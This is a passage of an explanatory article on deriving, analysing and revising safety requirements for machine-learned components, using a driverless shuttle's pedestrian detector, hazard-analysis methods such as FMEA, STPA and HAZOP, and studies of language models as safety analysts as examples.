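# Changing the safety requirements of a learned system after safety analysis

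## What a safety requirement for a learned component says, and how it can be insufficient

A safety requirement is a written condition that a system must meet so that it does not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices write these requirements early, test the finished system against them, and use the results to argue that it is safe enough for a stated use. They developed this practice for machinery and hand-written software, where an engineer can trace a behaviour to a drawing or a line of code. Many of these systems now also contain a trained model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour is learned from examples. The learned component is this model together with the processing just before and after it, and the encompassing system is the vehicle, machine or service that contains it.

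Requirements for a learned component often need to change after a first version exists. Developers may find that a model meets every written requirement but the vehicle still behaves dangerously, or that no model they can train reaches the required performance level. To revise a requirement, they need to know where it came from and which assumptions about the world it depends on.

### From a hazard to a dataset

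Suppose a town runs a small driverless shuttle at up to 36 km/h, and a front camera with a trained model has to detect pedestrians. The hazard, or potential source of harm, is that the shuttle keeps driving towards a person in its path. The shuttle's designers, and then the model's developers, write requirements in four layers based on this hazard.

| Layer | Who writes it | Wording for the shuttle |
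|---|---|---|
| System requirement | Designers of the shuttle | The shuttle shall stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path. |
| Allocated requirement | Designers of the shuttle, for the camera component | The component shall report any pedestrian in the path within half a second of that person coming within 25 m. |
| Model requirement | Model developers | The model shall find at least 99% of pedestrians who stand 20 to 25 m ahead, counted over single images. |
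| Dataset requirement | Model developers and data collectors | The training and test sets shall each contain adults, children and wheelchair users at 20 to 25 m, in daylight, at dusk and in rain. |

The 25 m come from simple arithmetic. At 36 km/h the shuttle covers 10 m every second. The camera component has half a second to report and the brakes need another half-second to take hold, which uses up 10 m. If the brakes then slow the shuttle by 5 m/s every second, it needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m more, and it stops 5 m short of the person. (Real thresholds take a good deal more work to derive.)

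A developer cannot train towards "any pedestrian" but can measure recall, the share of the pedestrians present that the model finds. The model requirement therefore replaces a duty towards every person with a proportion of images, which doesn't show whether the model misses the same person in several images in a row. Misses in neighbouring images are rarely independent, because whatever hides a person in one image, such as dark clothing or a lamp post, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the camera takes ten images a second, the model has about five chances to find someone in time, and it is more likely to miss all five than the one in ten billion that independent misses at 1% each would give.

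For road vehicles, the main guidance on the lower layers is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers the risk of unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements. It excludes hazard analysis, which stays with the engineers of the whole vehicle, so the process it describes can start only once the system requirements exist.

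This guidance is least detailed on the step from the vehicle down to the model. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability, the recorded links from vehicle-level safety down to the model, but offers no method for it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's acceptable risk has already been broken down into error rates and similar targets for the AI component, and that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves but can ask a waiting driver to take over. In practice, the lower layers also influence the higher ones. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, calls for repeated feedback between the AI system and the vehicle's safety concept.

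### Performance, robustness and the conditions of use

The 99% in the table is a performance requirement, which sets how often the model must be right over a stated population of inputs. A robustness requirement limits how far the output may change when the input changes in a way that should not matter. For the shuttle, it might read "if the model finds a pedestrian in an image, it shall still find that pedestrian when the brightness changes by up to a fifth".

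Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, show what each kind could look like. Their sample performance specification fixes the mix of conditions at 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, then sets targets for each condition. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians on a fine day but only 85% on a rainy night, when they let vehicles take priority. They argue that ordinary test data doesn't capture robustness, because a test set contains single points and robustness concerns the space around them. They propose artificially disturbing a test image by increasing amounts and measuring the largest disturbance at which the model still answers correctly. The distinction between the two kinds depends partly on how the requirement is written, since rain can be treated as a condition with its own recall target or as a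 disturbance that must not change the answer.

Both kinds of requirement hold only within limits. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. The shuttle's ODD might cover marked town streets, speeds up to 36 km/h, and daylight and dusk, but not snow. The input space is every input that could reach the model, which for a camera means every possible grid of pixel values. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, stress the difference between a domain described in words such as "dusk" or "junction" and the sensor data that a network receives. An ageing sensor, for instance, changes the images even when the streets and weather stay the same, so a shuttle can remain inside its ODD while its camera delivers images unlike any in the training set.

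### When the specification does not guarantee the requirement

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a test for whether a specification is good enough. It involves three kinds of statement. The requirement R is a condition that people want to be true in the world. The specification S fixes what the machine must do. The domain assumptions W describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The work of specifying is finished when

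W, S ⊨ R

which means that R holds in every situation in which W is true and the machine meets S. Zave sums up the lesson of their 1997 paper, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, by calling the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

For the shuttle, R is the system requirement that it stop before reaching a pedestrian. S is the camera component's duty, as described in the allocated and model requirements. W contains everything else in the arithmetic: the brakes slow the shuttle by 5 m/s every second, nothing hides a person at 25 m, and nobody enters the path closer than that. Some of these are facts, and others are promises by somebody else, such as the brake figure, which the brake supplier has to make true. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) makes the same point with a train's doors, where the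 requirement on the train follows from the software requirement only if assumptions about the sensor and the actuator also hold. Writing those assumptions down lets the software team check them with the people responsible for the parts.

The condition can fail because S is too weak. The requirement for the shuttle's model pools all pedestrians. If children make up 1% of the pedestrians in the test set, a model can miss 60% of the children and 0.4% of the adults and still pass, because its misses add up to just under 1% of all pedestrians. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a driving simulator. They paired a learned pedestrian detector with fixed braking logic and varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and crossing direction. The vehicle failed to brake properly in cases that included children who looked small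 in the image, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather.

It can also fail because W is false. If wet leaves halve the shuttle's deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the shuttle needs 20 m to stop. The camera component reports the pedestrian on time, but braking starts only 15 m away, so the shuttle hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h. The learned component met its specification in full, so retraining it towards that specification would not have prevented the collision.

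R itself may also be wrong or missing. A child who runs out from between parked cars is not "in the path" until it is too late, and R as written allows the shuttle to pass the parked cars at full speed. No requirement covers false alarms either, so a model that reports a pedestrian in every image has a recall of 100% and satisfies every row of the table, even though the shuttle would brake when nobody is there and throw standing passengers to the floor.

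Real projects also miss requirements for procedural reasons, such as stopping after an analysis that covers only faults. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, examined a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. They first analysed its unintended activation under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for hazards caused by faults. Because the driver stays responsible, they put the event in the lowest class, which brings no special safety requirements. A second analysis, of hazards that arise without any fault, showed that the perception software could wrongly classify a road as suitable and lead the driver to let go of the wheel, with severe injury as a possible result. Because of this second analysis, they added a requirement that several different kinds of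 sensing confirm the vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD).

Bennaceur and colleagues treat every failure in testing as evidence that the domain assumptions W are incomplete, that the requirements are inadequate or unrealistic, or that the specification S does not satisfy them. We cannot tell which from the formula alone. After the wet-leaf accident, the designers could require detection at 35 m, which strengthens S, or keep the shuttle off leaf-covered roads, which narrows the range of conditions that W has to describe.

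### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Road-vehicle engineers take their terms for these shortcomings from ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). The standard covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, when a vehicle does something dangerous because its specification or its abilities fall short. ISO/PAS 8800 extends these concepts to AI elements.

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. ISO also counts specifications that leave a vehicle unable to prevent or catch foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. In one of ISO's examples, the system cannot properly process an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it. The term also covers requirements that engineers derive from safety analysis or from assumptions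 about other parts of the vehicle. A false W will therefore usually count as an insufficiency of specification too, because the requirement based on it, such as the shuttle's 25 m, is too weak for the real world.

A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability with the same effect. ISO lists limited sensor range, limited computing performance and limited actuation. If the shuttle's camera cannot resolve a person in dark clothing at 25 m at dusk, the requirement may be sound even though the equipment cannot meet it.

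A triggering condition is the specific circumstance in a driving scenario that sets off the chain of events leading to hazardous behaviour. ISO describes an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The triggering condition is whatever in the scene led to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor recognition. The definitions depend on one another. A gap in a specification counts as an insufficiency only if some condition can turn it into hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls it "potential" until engineers have established that. Finding insufficiencies therefore requires thinking through the conditions of use as well as reading the requirements.

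When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one component, that component produces an output insufficiency, such as a missed pedestrian or a wrong label. Whether this endangers anyone depends on the rest of the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network processing an unfamiliar sign that means stop. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the vehicle may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the vehicle still stops, even though the output is wrong.

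This case also shows how the two kinds of insufficiency overlap in a learned component. ISO treats an uncommon sign as a gap in the specification when nobody specified it. Abrecht and colleagues attribute the problem with an unfamiliar sign to the network's training, which included nothing similar. The same crash could count as either kind, depending on how the requirements are written. The network's performance is insufficient if they cover "all signs that order a stop", and the specification is insufficient if they list known signs and omit this one.

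The terms may still change. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. In October 2026 it registered the first part of a new series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, which will redefine the vocabulary.

### Whether the data are the specification

A complete specification of the shuttle's detector would give the correct output for every possible image. Nobody can list them all, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 different forms. Nobody knows a rule that could replace the list either. ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted by Nolte and colleagues, includes this limit in its definition of an AI model as a construct that draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Developers instead collect images, have people label them, and train the model to reproduce the labels, hoping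 it will also be right about images that fall between the ones they collected.

Written descriptions are useful only down to a certain level of detail. Abrecht and colleagues note that engineers can describe a junction by its lanes, signs, traffic and weather, but the possible combinations become practically endless as the description approaches the level of pixels. They would use the operational design domain (ODD) to plan where and when to record, and rely on varied real-world recordings to supply the details nobody can specify.

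Some engineers conclude that the data are the specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the US advisory body, takes this position, saying that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has. There is a good deal to be said for this view, because the sentence "detect pedestrians" changes nothing in a network until someone turns it into labelled images. The labels also settle questions that the sentence leaves open, such as whether a person on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window is a pedestrian. Kuwajima and colleagues instead treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design. They say developers should specify the test data from the expected conditions of use. The common practice of splitting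 one pool of images at random gives two sets that resemble each other and may both differ from actual street conditions.

Treating the training data as the whole specification leaves no standard by which the data could be wrong. The National Academies report mentions a classifier that told bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. If the training images are the whole specification, a model that reproduces all their labels by looking for snow has met it. Calling that model faulty requires a statement from outside the data, such as that the answer must not depend on the background. Labelling mistakes raise the same difficulty, because an annotator who overlooks a pedestrian has specified that nobody is there.

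Training data also don't show how bad the consequences of an error would be. Abrecht and colleagues observe that training usually gives each example the same weight, whereas safety engineers multiply how often something happens by how bad it is. A missed child at 20 m therefore counts the same as a missed adult at 80 m, unless someone decides otherwise and changes the weights or the sampling. That decision is based on the hazard at the top of the layers.

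The National Academies report soon qualifies the strong form of the view, acknowledging that a specification made of data is always incomplete and that safety then depends on the model behaving smoothly between its examples. It also calls for designers to specify how much data each component needs and which kinds of variation the data must show, and for a separate team to draw up its own data requirements for testing. These are ordinary written requirements for datasets, which engineers can review, dispute and trace to a hazard. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Knauss, 2025) gives a further reason to write them down, because the choice of a training set often contains unstated assumptions about where the system will operate. A shuttle team that records data only between May and September has added the assumption of no snow to W, but a reviewer will not find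 that assumption in the requirements.

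## How safety analysis exposes a missing or wrong requirement

Engineers use safety analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm and for their causes, to find assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as the shuttle team's "no snow". Rereading the requirements will not reveal these assumptions. The four common methods each start from a different description of the system, such as a parts list or a diagram of who controls what, so they tend to find different gaps in the requirements. All four work best on systems whose behaviour somebody designed, and each is harder to apply to a trained model.

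### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of the system's parts or the steps in a process. *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks* describes it as a bottom-up procedure. Analysts break the system down to the lowest level they want to consider, ask how each item at that level could fail, and trace the effects up through the larger assemblies. They also record the cause of each failure and whatever would reveal it in time. Many teams then rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* recommends using this number to decide what to act on first.

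For the shuttle, one row might list a film of rainwater on the camera lens as the failure mode and a blurred image in which the model misses people as the effect. Nothing on board would detect the blur. A team that rates this 9 for severity, 6 for likelihood and 7 for detection gets 378 out of a possible 1,000. In the worksheet's last column, which holds corrective actions, the team turns the finding into a requirement that the shuttle's original four layers lacked: "The component shall report a blurred lens within one second, and the shuttle shall then slow to walking pace."

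The row for the trained model is less useful. A network has millions of adjustable numbers, and none has a separate function whose failure an engineer could imagine. The row tends to list "misses a pedestrian" as the failure, "insufficient training" as the cause and "improve training" as the action, which adds nothing to the 99% recall already required. Analysts learn more if they list the steps that produced the model, such as recording, labelling and sampling, and ask how each could go wrong. FMEA is also of little use when no item fails. In the wet-leaf accident, the camera component met its specification and the brakes were in good order, so a team working through failures part by part could easily have failed to foresee the accident.

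### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis works backward from one unwanted event, such as "the shuttle hits a pedestrian". Analysts list the event's direct causes, joining them with OR where any one is enough and with AND where several must coincide. They then do the same for each cause until they reach basic events whose frequency they can estimate. Engineers often call the result a cause tree when the causes include more than faults. Once the team has decided how often the unwanted event may occur, it divides that allowance among the branches, and each basic event gets a maximum rate, which becomes a requirement.

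A single missed detection makes a poor basic event in a fault tree, because the model will often detect the person in the next image. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, therefore use sequences of errors. They start from a dangerous vehicle behaviour and work back to the broadest set of error sequences that would still cause it.

The shuttle's 25 m distance allows half a second for detection and leaves a 5 m margin, which the shuttle covers in another half-second, so the model has one second to find the person. At ten images a second, the basic event is "the model misses the same person in ten images in a row". The resulting requirement limits how often this may happen per approach, which a requirement of 99% recall over single images does not do. Czarnecki and Kuwajima likewise express requirements on AI components as upper bounds on how often a hazardous error pattern may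 occur.

The fault tree ends at the network, because nobody can draw AND and OR gates inside it. The miss rate has to come from tests on sequences of images, because misses tend to occur in consecutive images. A fault tree also contains only the causes of the event at its top. Even a team that carefully analyzes "the shuttle hits a pedestrian" will not discover that a false alarm can make the shuttle brake and throw standing passengers to the floor.

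### HAZOP and its guide words

A team doing a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, would quickly notice those passengers. The team goes through the design's intended behaviour one function or flow at a time, applying a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and existing protection. If the protection looks inadequate, the team recommends a change, which becomes a requirement. Czarnecki and Kuwajima try this on a feature that controls a car's speed. "No" or "less" braking could make the car hit the vehicle ahead, while "more" braking could get it hit from behind. On the shuttle, considering "more braking than intended" leads the team directly to the missing requirement on false alarms.

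Guide words describe how an output can be wrong, but not which inputs will make it wrong. The table has a single entry for "no detection", which covers both missing an adult in daylight and missing a child at dusk, even though the model's performance on the two may differ greatly. A team can reduce this problem by also applying the guide words to the conditions of use ("less light", "more people"). HAZOP also assumes agreement on what the system is meant to do. If only the labels determine whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, the team cannot tell whether leaving that person out is a deviation.

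### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, rests on the observation that accidents can happen when every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, set out its four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that matter to anyone with a stake in the system, and the hazards that could lead to them. They turn each hazard round into a constraint that the system must satisfy.
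2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and devices control what, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. They look for unsafe control actions.
4. They ask what could lead a controller to take those actions.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue it for too short or too long a time. Considering how the shuttle's "brake" command could be applied for too short a time exposes a missing requirement. Suppose the shuttle has slowed to a crawl and the pedestrian is 3 m away, mostly below the edge of the picture. The model stops detecting the pedestrian, and the shuttle releases its brakes. The component has still met both of its existing requirements, because the model requirement covers only people 20 to 25 m ahead and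 the allocated requirement covers only the first report. Inverting the unsafe action gives the missing requirement: "The component shall go on reporting a pedestrian until that person has left the path." STPA can therefore produce requirements at its first step, from the hazards, and again after its third.

The analysis grows quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that analyzing a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios that explain them.

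The fourth step is also the hardest with a trained model. An analyst can read hand-written braking logic to see what would make it release the brakes, but has to run experiments to find out why a network stopped detecting a person. The diagram may also show a perception model as a single feedback arrow, which doesn't distinguish failing to detect children from failing to detect everyone.

### Two methods applied to a mammography robot

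In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied both STPA and a descendant of HAZOP to MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that support patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold the patients because of the radiation. Thermal sensors track the patient's posture, and force sensors in the arms help keep the support gentle.

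The team began by modelling the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity. They drew it as a flow diagram with eight stages, from start-up to releasing the patient, and wrote 19 requirements based on it. They then carried out SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems. For each action and decision in the diagram, a group of clinical, technical and legal experts considered what would happen under five guide words: omission (it does not occur), commission (it occurs when it should not), early, late and value (its content is wrong). They skipped guide words that made no sense for a particular decision. They listed 77 deviations and rated 33 of them "high", meaning there was a credible path to patient harm, unsafe motion or unintended radiation.

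The team then applied STPA only to people's actions, because SHARD had already covered technical faults. They found 35 unsafe control actions. In one, a radiographer approves a movement plan without reviewing its safety margins, and in another, a patient moves before the arms have returned to a safe position. They also listed seven errors that can occur at any stage, such as trusting the automation too much.

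The two analyses led the team to change all 19 requirements and add eight. These are some of the changes, in shortened form:

| Original requirement | Problem | Revised or new requirement | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the radiographer's commands in under one second. | The arms could move before the patient is ready. | Act on a command only when start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready. The one-second limit applies from then on. | SHARD |
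| Allow the radiographer or patient to stop the session immediately. | Speech recognition could miss the word "stop", or the screen software could stall. | Send stop requests to the whole system through a priority channel that does not depend on the screen. | SHARD |
| Detect fatigue or discomfort. | The patient may be afraid or unable to speak up, and the radiographer may carry on. | Check the patient's wellbeing before each exposure and major movement. | STPA |
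| None | The radiographer may trust a posture reading that is still unstable. | Show when an automated decision is provisional or awaits confirmation. | STPA |
| None | The X-ray could start while the patient or the arms are moving. | Lock the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still, and both patient and radiographer have agreed. | Both |

The one-second rule was wrong as written, because a robot that followed it would have to move a patient who wasn't ready. The stop requirement was correct but too weak, because it specified the result but didn't address how a stop request could get lost.

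Stefanakos and colleagues tagged each change with the method that led to it. By these tags, 13 of the 27 final requirements reflect SHARD alone, seven STPA alone and seven both. SHARD drew attention to faults inside the machine, such as wrong units in a movement plan or a stop command that reaches only some of the motors. The requirements that only STPA produced mostly concern what people know and believe. One requires a visible indication of whether the robot or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next stage, and another requires patients to confirm that they have understood critical instructions.

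These counts are a poor measure of the methods. STPA could not find technical faults because the team had put them outside its scope. The tags are also imprecise. The revised requirement to check the patient's wellbeing carries only an STPA tag, although the SHARD table already recommends a mandatory check before each new step. Even so, the second analysis led to three entirely new requirements that the team did not credit to SHARD, which is decent evidence for doing a second analysis that starts from a different description of the system.

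The study is less useful on the software that estimates posture, which is the part of the robot most likely to be a trained model. The SHARD table lists misclassification, an obstructed view and poor lighting as causes of a wrongly detected posture. Its recommendations are extra sensing, confirmation by the radiographer and a more robust detector. The revised requirements block arm adjustments while "posture confidence is low", but give no threshold for low confidence. They also don't set an error rate for the posture estimate or list the kinds of patient that the training data must cover, although many of the intended patients use wheelchairs. The team added safeguards around the model, but the model and dataset requirements still need to be written.

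The team worked from a modelled procedure and expert judgement, not from a robot in clinical use. They describe the new requirements as inputs to later testing, so it is not yet known whether the requirements would prevent the hazards.

### Language models as analysts

Much of the work in these methods is filling in tables, which language models do cheaply. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to help with an STPA of a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. One hazard they would not have anticipated was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. They designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards, concerning personalisation,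 monitoring and withdrawal of consent, but not for this one, which could injure a hiker. The study is a position paper with one worked example and does not test the accuracy of the analysis.

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested it with the same model and an aircraft braking example from the standard STPA handbook. Reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 generated unsafe control actions and 49 of 50 generated loss scenarios correct and useful. The loss scenario result is less impressive than it looks, because 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards that the prompt included from unrelated examples in the handbook, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 correct and useful, although the diagram in the prompt showed an aircraft's brakes. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training.

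Industrial records are a harder test. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 analyses by certified engineers of one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested. They ran nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of these cases. The models were very good at naming the people at risk, but their accounts of how the harm would happen matched the engineers' poorly. Another language model rated the match from 0 to 1, and none of the nine scored above 0.20. In one case, one model left out that the road ran downhill and that the next car was 33 m ahead.

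The nine models did badly at rating risk, too. Under ISO 26262, this rating decides whether a hazard gets special safety requirements. The best model's F1 score across the risk classes was 0.261, where 1 is perfect, and a simple set of rules scored 0.171. When Wu and colleagues told the models to reason step by step first, the share of hazards that the models wrongly put in the class without special requirements rose from 15% to 41%. The requirements those hazards need would never be written. Some disagreement is normal, but two engineers who checked the reference answers agreed on about 90% of them.

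Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, tried to build checks into the analysis tool itself. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. An ordinary program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. Automatic checks look for faults typical of these tools, such as a reference to a safety standard that doesn't exist or a constraint too vague to test. If they find errors, the tool blocks distribution of the report unless an engineer overrides the block and records a reason. The researchers derived rules for the tool by running STPA on AI-assisted safety tools in general.

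They tested the rules with 20 requests designed to provoke a bad analysis and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Adding 21 task-specific rules to the prompt raised the average from 1.03 to 1.85, whereas a general list of helpful, harmless and honest principles raised it only to 1.05. The number of unsafe control actions also depended heavily on the model. On three ordinary systems (emergency braking, an infusion pump and a landing controller for drones), GPT-4o produced an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The program creates the slots mechanically, so the difference must come from how many controllers and actions each model put into the control structure and how many slots it dismissed.

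The self-analysis gave less stable results. In an early run, stricter rules seemed to help the tool find more of the hazards specific to AI tools, but the effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment under fixed settings. In the repeat, the tool covered six of the eight relevant principles with no rules and three with the full set. No practising safety engineers have independently scored the tool's analyses, so the results show that it follows its own rules better, but not whether it finds the right hazards.

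*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI-based system that outlines organs on scans and plans radiotherapy. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the system, and the larger one listed 290 possible failures. A team of physicists, engineers and developers who knew the system then questioned four language models and collected 190 candidate failures. They discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that neither earlier analysis contained.

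The most serious failure was staff skipping the manual quality checks because they assume the software or a colleague has done them. The team rated it 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 9 for detection, giving a risk priority number of 360. Another of the 79 failures, biased outlines for specific ethnic groups, would point towards a new dataset requirement. The study had no comparison group, though, so the same team might have found some of these failures in another session without the models. The models' risk scores were also unreliable, averaging 110 compared with 36 for the experts' scores.

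The usual proposal is for a language model to draft the analysis and an expert to review it. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on 126 fault trees, used this approach for all but three trees, which experts wrote by hand. Review works well against invented hazards, which appear in the draft, and it takes only the reviewer's time. It works much less well against hazards the model missed, because nothing in the draft points to them. Engineers who start from a fluent list of 50 hazards may also stop looking when they reach the end of it, and Hong and colleagues warn that developers without safety training may carry out a shallower analysis. Using models to save work is therefore least risky when experts make their own list first and use the models to extend it, as in the radiotherapy study.

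### Why no list of hazards is known to be complete

Tetteh and colleagues call their system of slots "completeness by construction", but it is complete only for what the diagram shows. If a diagram shows 20 control actions, 80 questions cover all of them, and a program can check that each has an answer. A controller missing from the diagram gets no slots. The other methods have the same limit. An FMEA can cover every part on the list and a HAZOP every flow in the drawing, but neither includes a step that proves the list or the drawing matches the world. In Zave and Jackson's terms, analysts rely on their own domain assumptions W, so they may never consider a hazard that arises only when W is false.

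Failures are harder to anticipate in a trained model, because nobody can list its possible inputs or infer its likely failures from its design. Analysts also have limited time. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, a report on a radiotherapy course, notes that the groups mainly recorded common failures from routine practice because discussion time was limited.

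Practitioners respond by searching from several directions. They combine methods, as the MammoBot team and the analysts of the hands-off driving feature did.

They can also have two analysts work separately and use the overlap in their results to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose one finds 40 hazards and the other 30, with 20 in common. The second analyst found half of the first one's hazards, so perhaps those 30 are half of all the hazards, which would make the total about 60. The two found 50 between them, leaving about 10 that neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. For hazards the estimate is probably too low, because analysts with similar training overlook similar things. It also depends on recognising when two entries describe the same hazard. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported total disagreement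 between language models that had given the same controllers different names.

People and records outside the analysis provide another check. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams each carry out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. They compared the teams' maps of the process with observations of the real one, showed the findings to other healthcare staff, and checked them against the hospital's incident reports. Incident reports are especially useful because they can describe events that nobody on the team thought possible.

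ISO 21448 assumes that the first list has gaps. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's summary of the process, developers test the dangerous scenarios they know, search for unknown ones, keep looking for problems once the vehicles are in operation, and add what they find to the analysis. However, field data arrive late, sometimes only after someone has been hurt, and a record with no failures is weak evidence that rare ones won't occur. When Nair and colleagues showed their ten highest-ranked failures to two user groups in South Africa, the clinicians found several plausible, even though most had not occurred in their practice.

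No result shows that the search is finished, so a team has to decide when to stop. It can reasonably stop when further rounds produce only repeated or minor findings. The team can then record which methods it used, who took part and how much field experience it drew on, so that it can describe the search in the safety case as thorough but not exhaustive. Tetteh and colleagues enforce this with a software check that rejects any analysis described in its own text as "complete".

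## Deciding whether the requirement, the data, the model or the test is at fault

If the shuttle's camera component misses a child at dusk during a test, engineers have to work out what is at fault before they change anything. Collecting more images of children at dusk and retraining the model wastes money if an annotator marked the child in the wrong place, and it may not be enough if the requirement allows the model to miss most children.

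*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, by Martin Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE, describes what a team typically does when testing reveals an error in an AI system. The team first evaluates the risk by estimating how much the failed test matters for safety. It then looks for the root cause, which may lie in the safety requirements, the datasets or the design of the model. Finally, it mitigates the error by preventing, detecting or controlling it, which may involve changing the requirements, the dataset, the model or the development process. Evaluating the risk first makes sense because a team can take a dangerous vehicle off the road long before it knows the cause.

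Root-cause analysis is the hardest of these steps. A team can break it down into five questions, starting with the explanations that are cheapest to check:

1. Is the test valid?
2. Did the behaviour break a written requirement?
3. If it broke none, is the specification too weak, or is a domain assumption false?
4. If it broke one, does the cause lie in the data, the model or the surrounding system?
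5. If repairs keep failing, can any available model meet the requirement?

### Tests that give the wrong answer

Bennaceur and colleagues pass a failure on to requirements analysis only if the test scenario is physically plausible and within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the system is meant for. They call a failure outside the ODD spurious. In their driving simulator, they counted failures in 50% fog as valid, because vehicles can plausibly meet such fog. They took extreme fog as a sign that nobody had properly defined the limits of the ODD. Engineers still have to act on that finding, because a vehicle can stay out of extreme fog only if a requirement sets a visibility limit and something on board measures visibility. A team can also misuse the rule to dismiss an awkward failure by declaring the scenario out of scope. Writing down the scope before testing makes this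 harder.

A test can also wrongly pass a model. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines an acceptably safe system by the share of real inputs that it handles correctly:

Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) and G(i) hold ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs where A(i) holds ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in operation. A(i) means the input fits the assumptions about the environment, G(i) means the output meets the safety guarantee, and AC is the lowest acceptable share. Nobody knows P exactly for a town's streets, so developers count failures in a test set instead, which gives every image the same weight.

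If the shuttle's model misses 10% of pedestrians in rain at dusk and 0.5% of all others, and 5% of the test pedestrians appear in rain at dusk, the overall miss rate is 0.975% and the model passes. In a wet November, when 20% of pedestrians appear in those conditions, the same model misses 2.4% of pedestrians. The test set had the wrong mix of conditions, and the requirements for the test set need correcting before anyone can judge the model.

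### Behaviour that broke no requirement

A single missed child breaks the shuttle's allocated requirement, which covers "any pedestrian", but not the model requirement, which allows one miss in a hundred. Engineers therefore have to check each layer separately, and finding where one passes and the next fails helps them locate the gap. If the model meets its requirement but the camera component breaks its own, the model requirement may be too weak a translation of the component requirement. If the component meets its requirement and the shuttle still hits someone, as in the wet-leaf accident, the engineers should check the assumptions about the brakes and the road.

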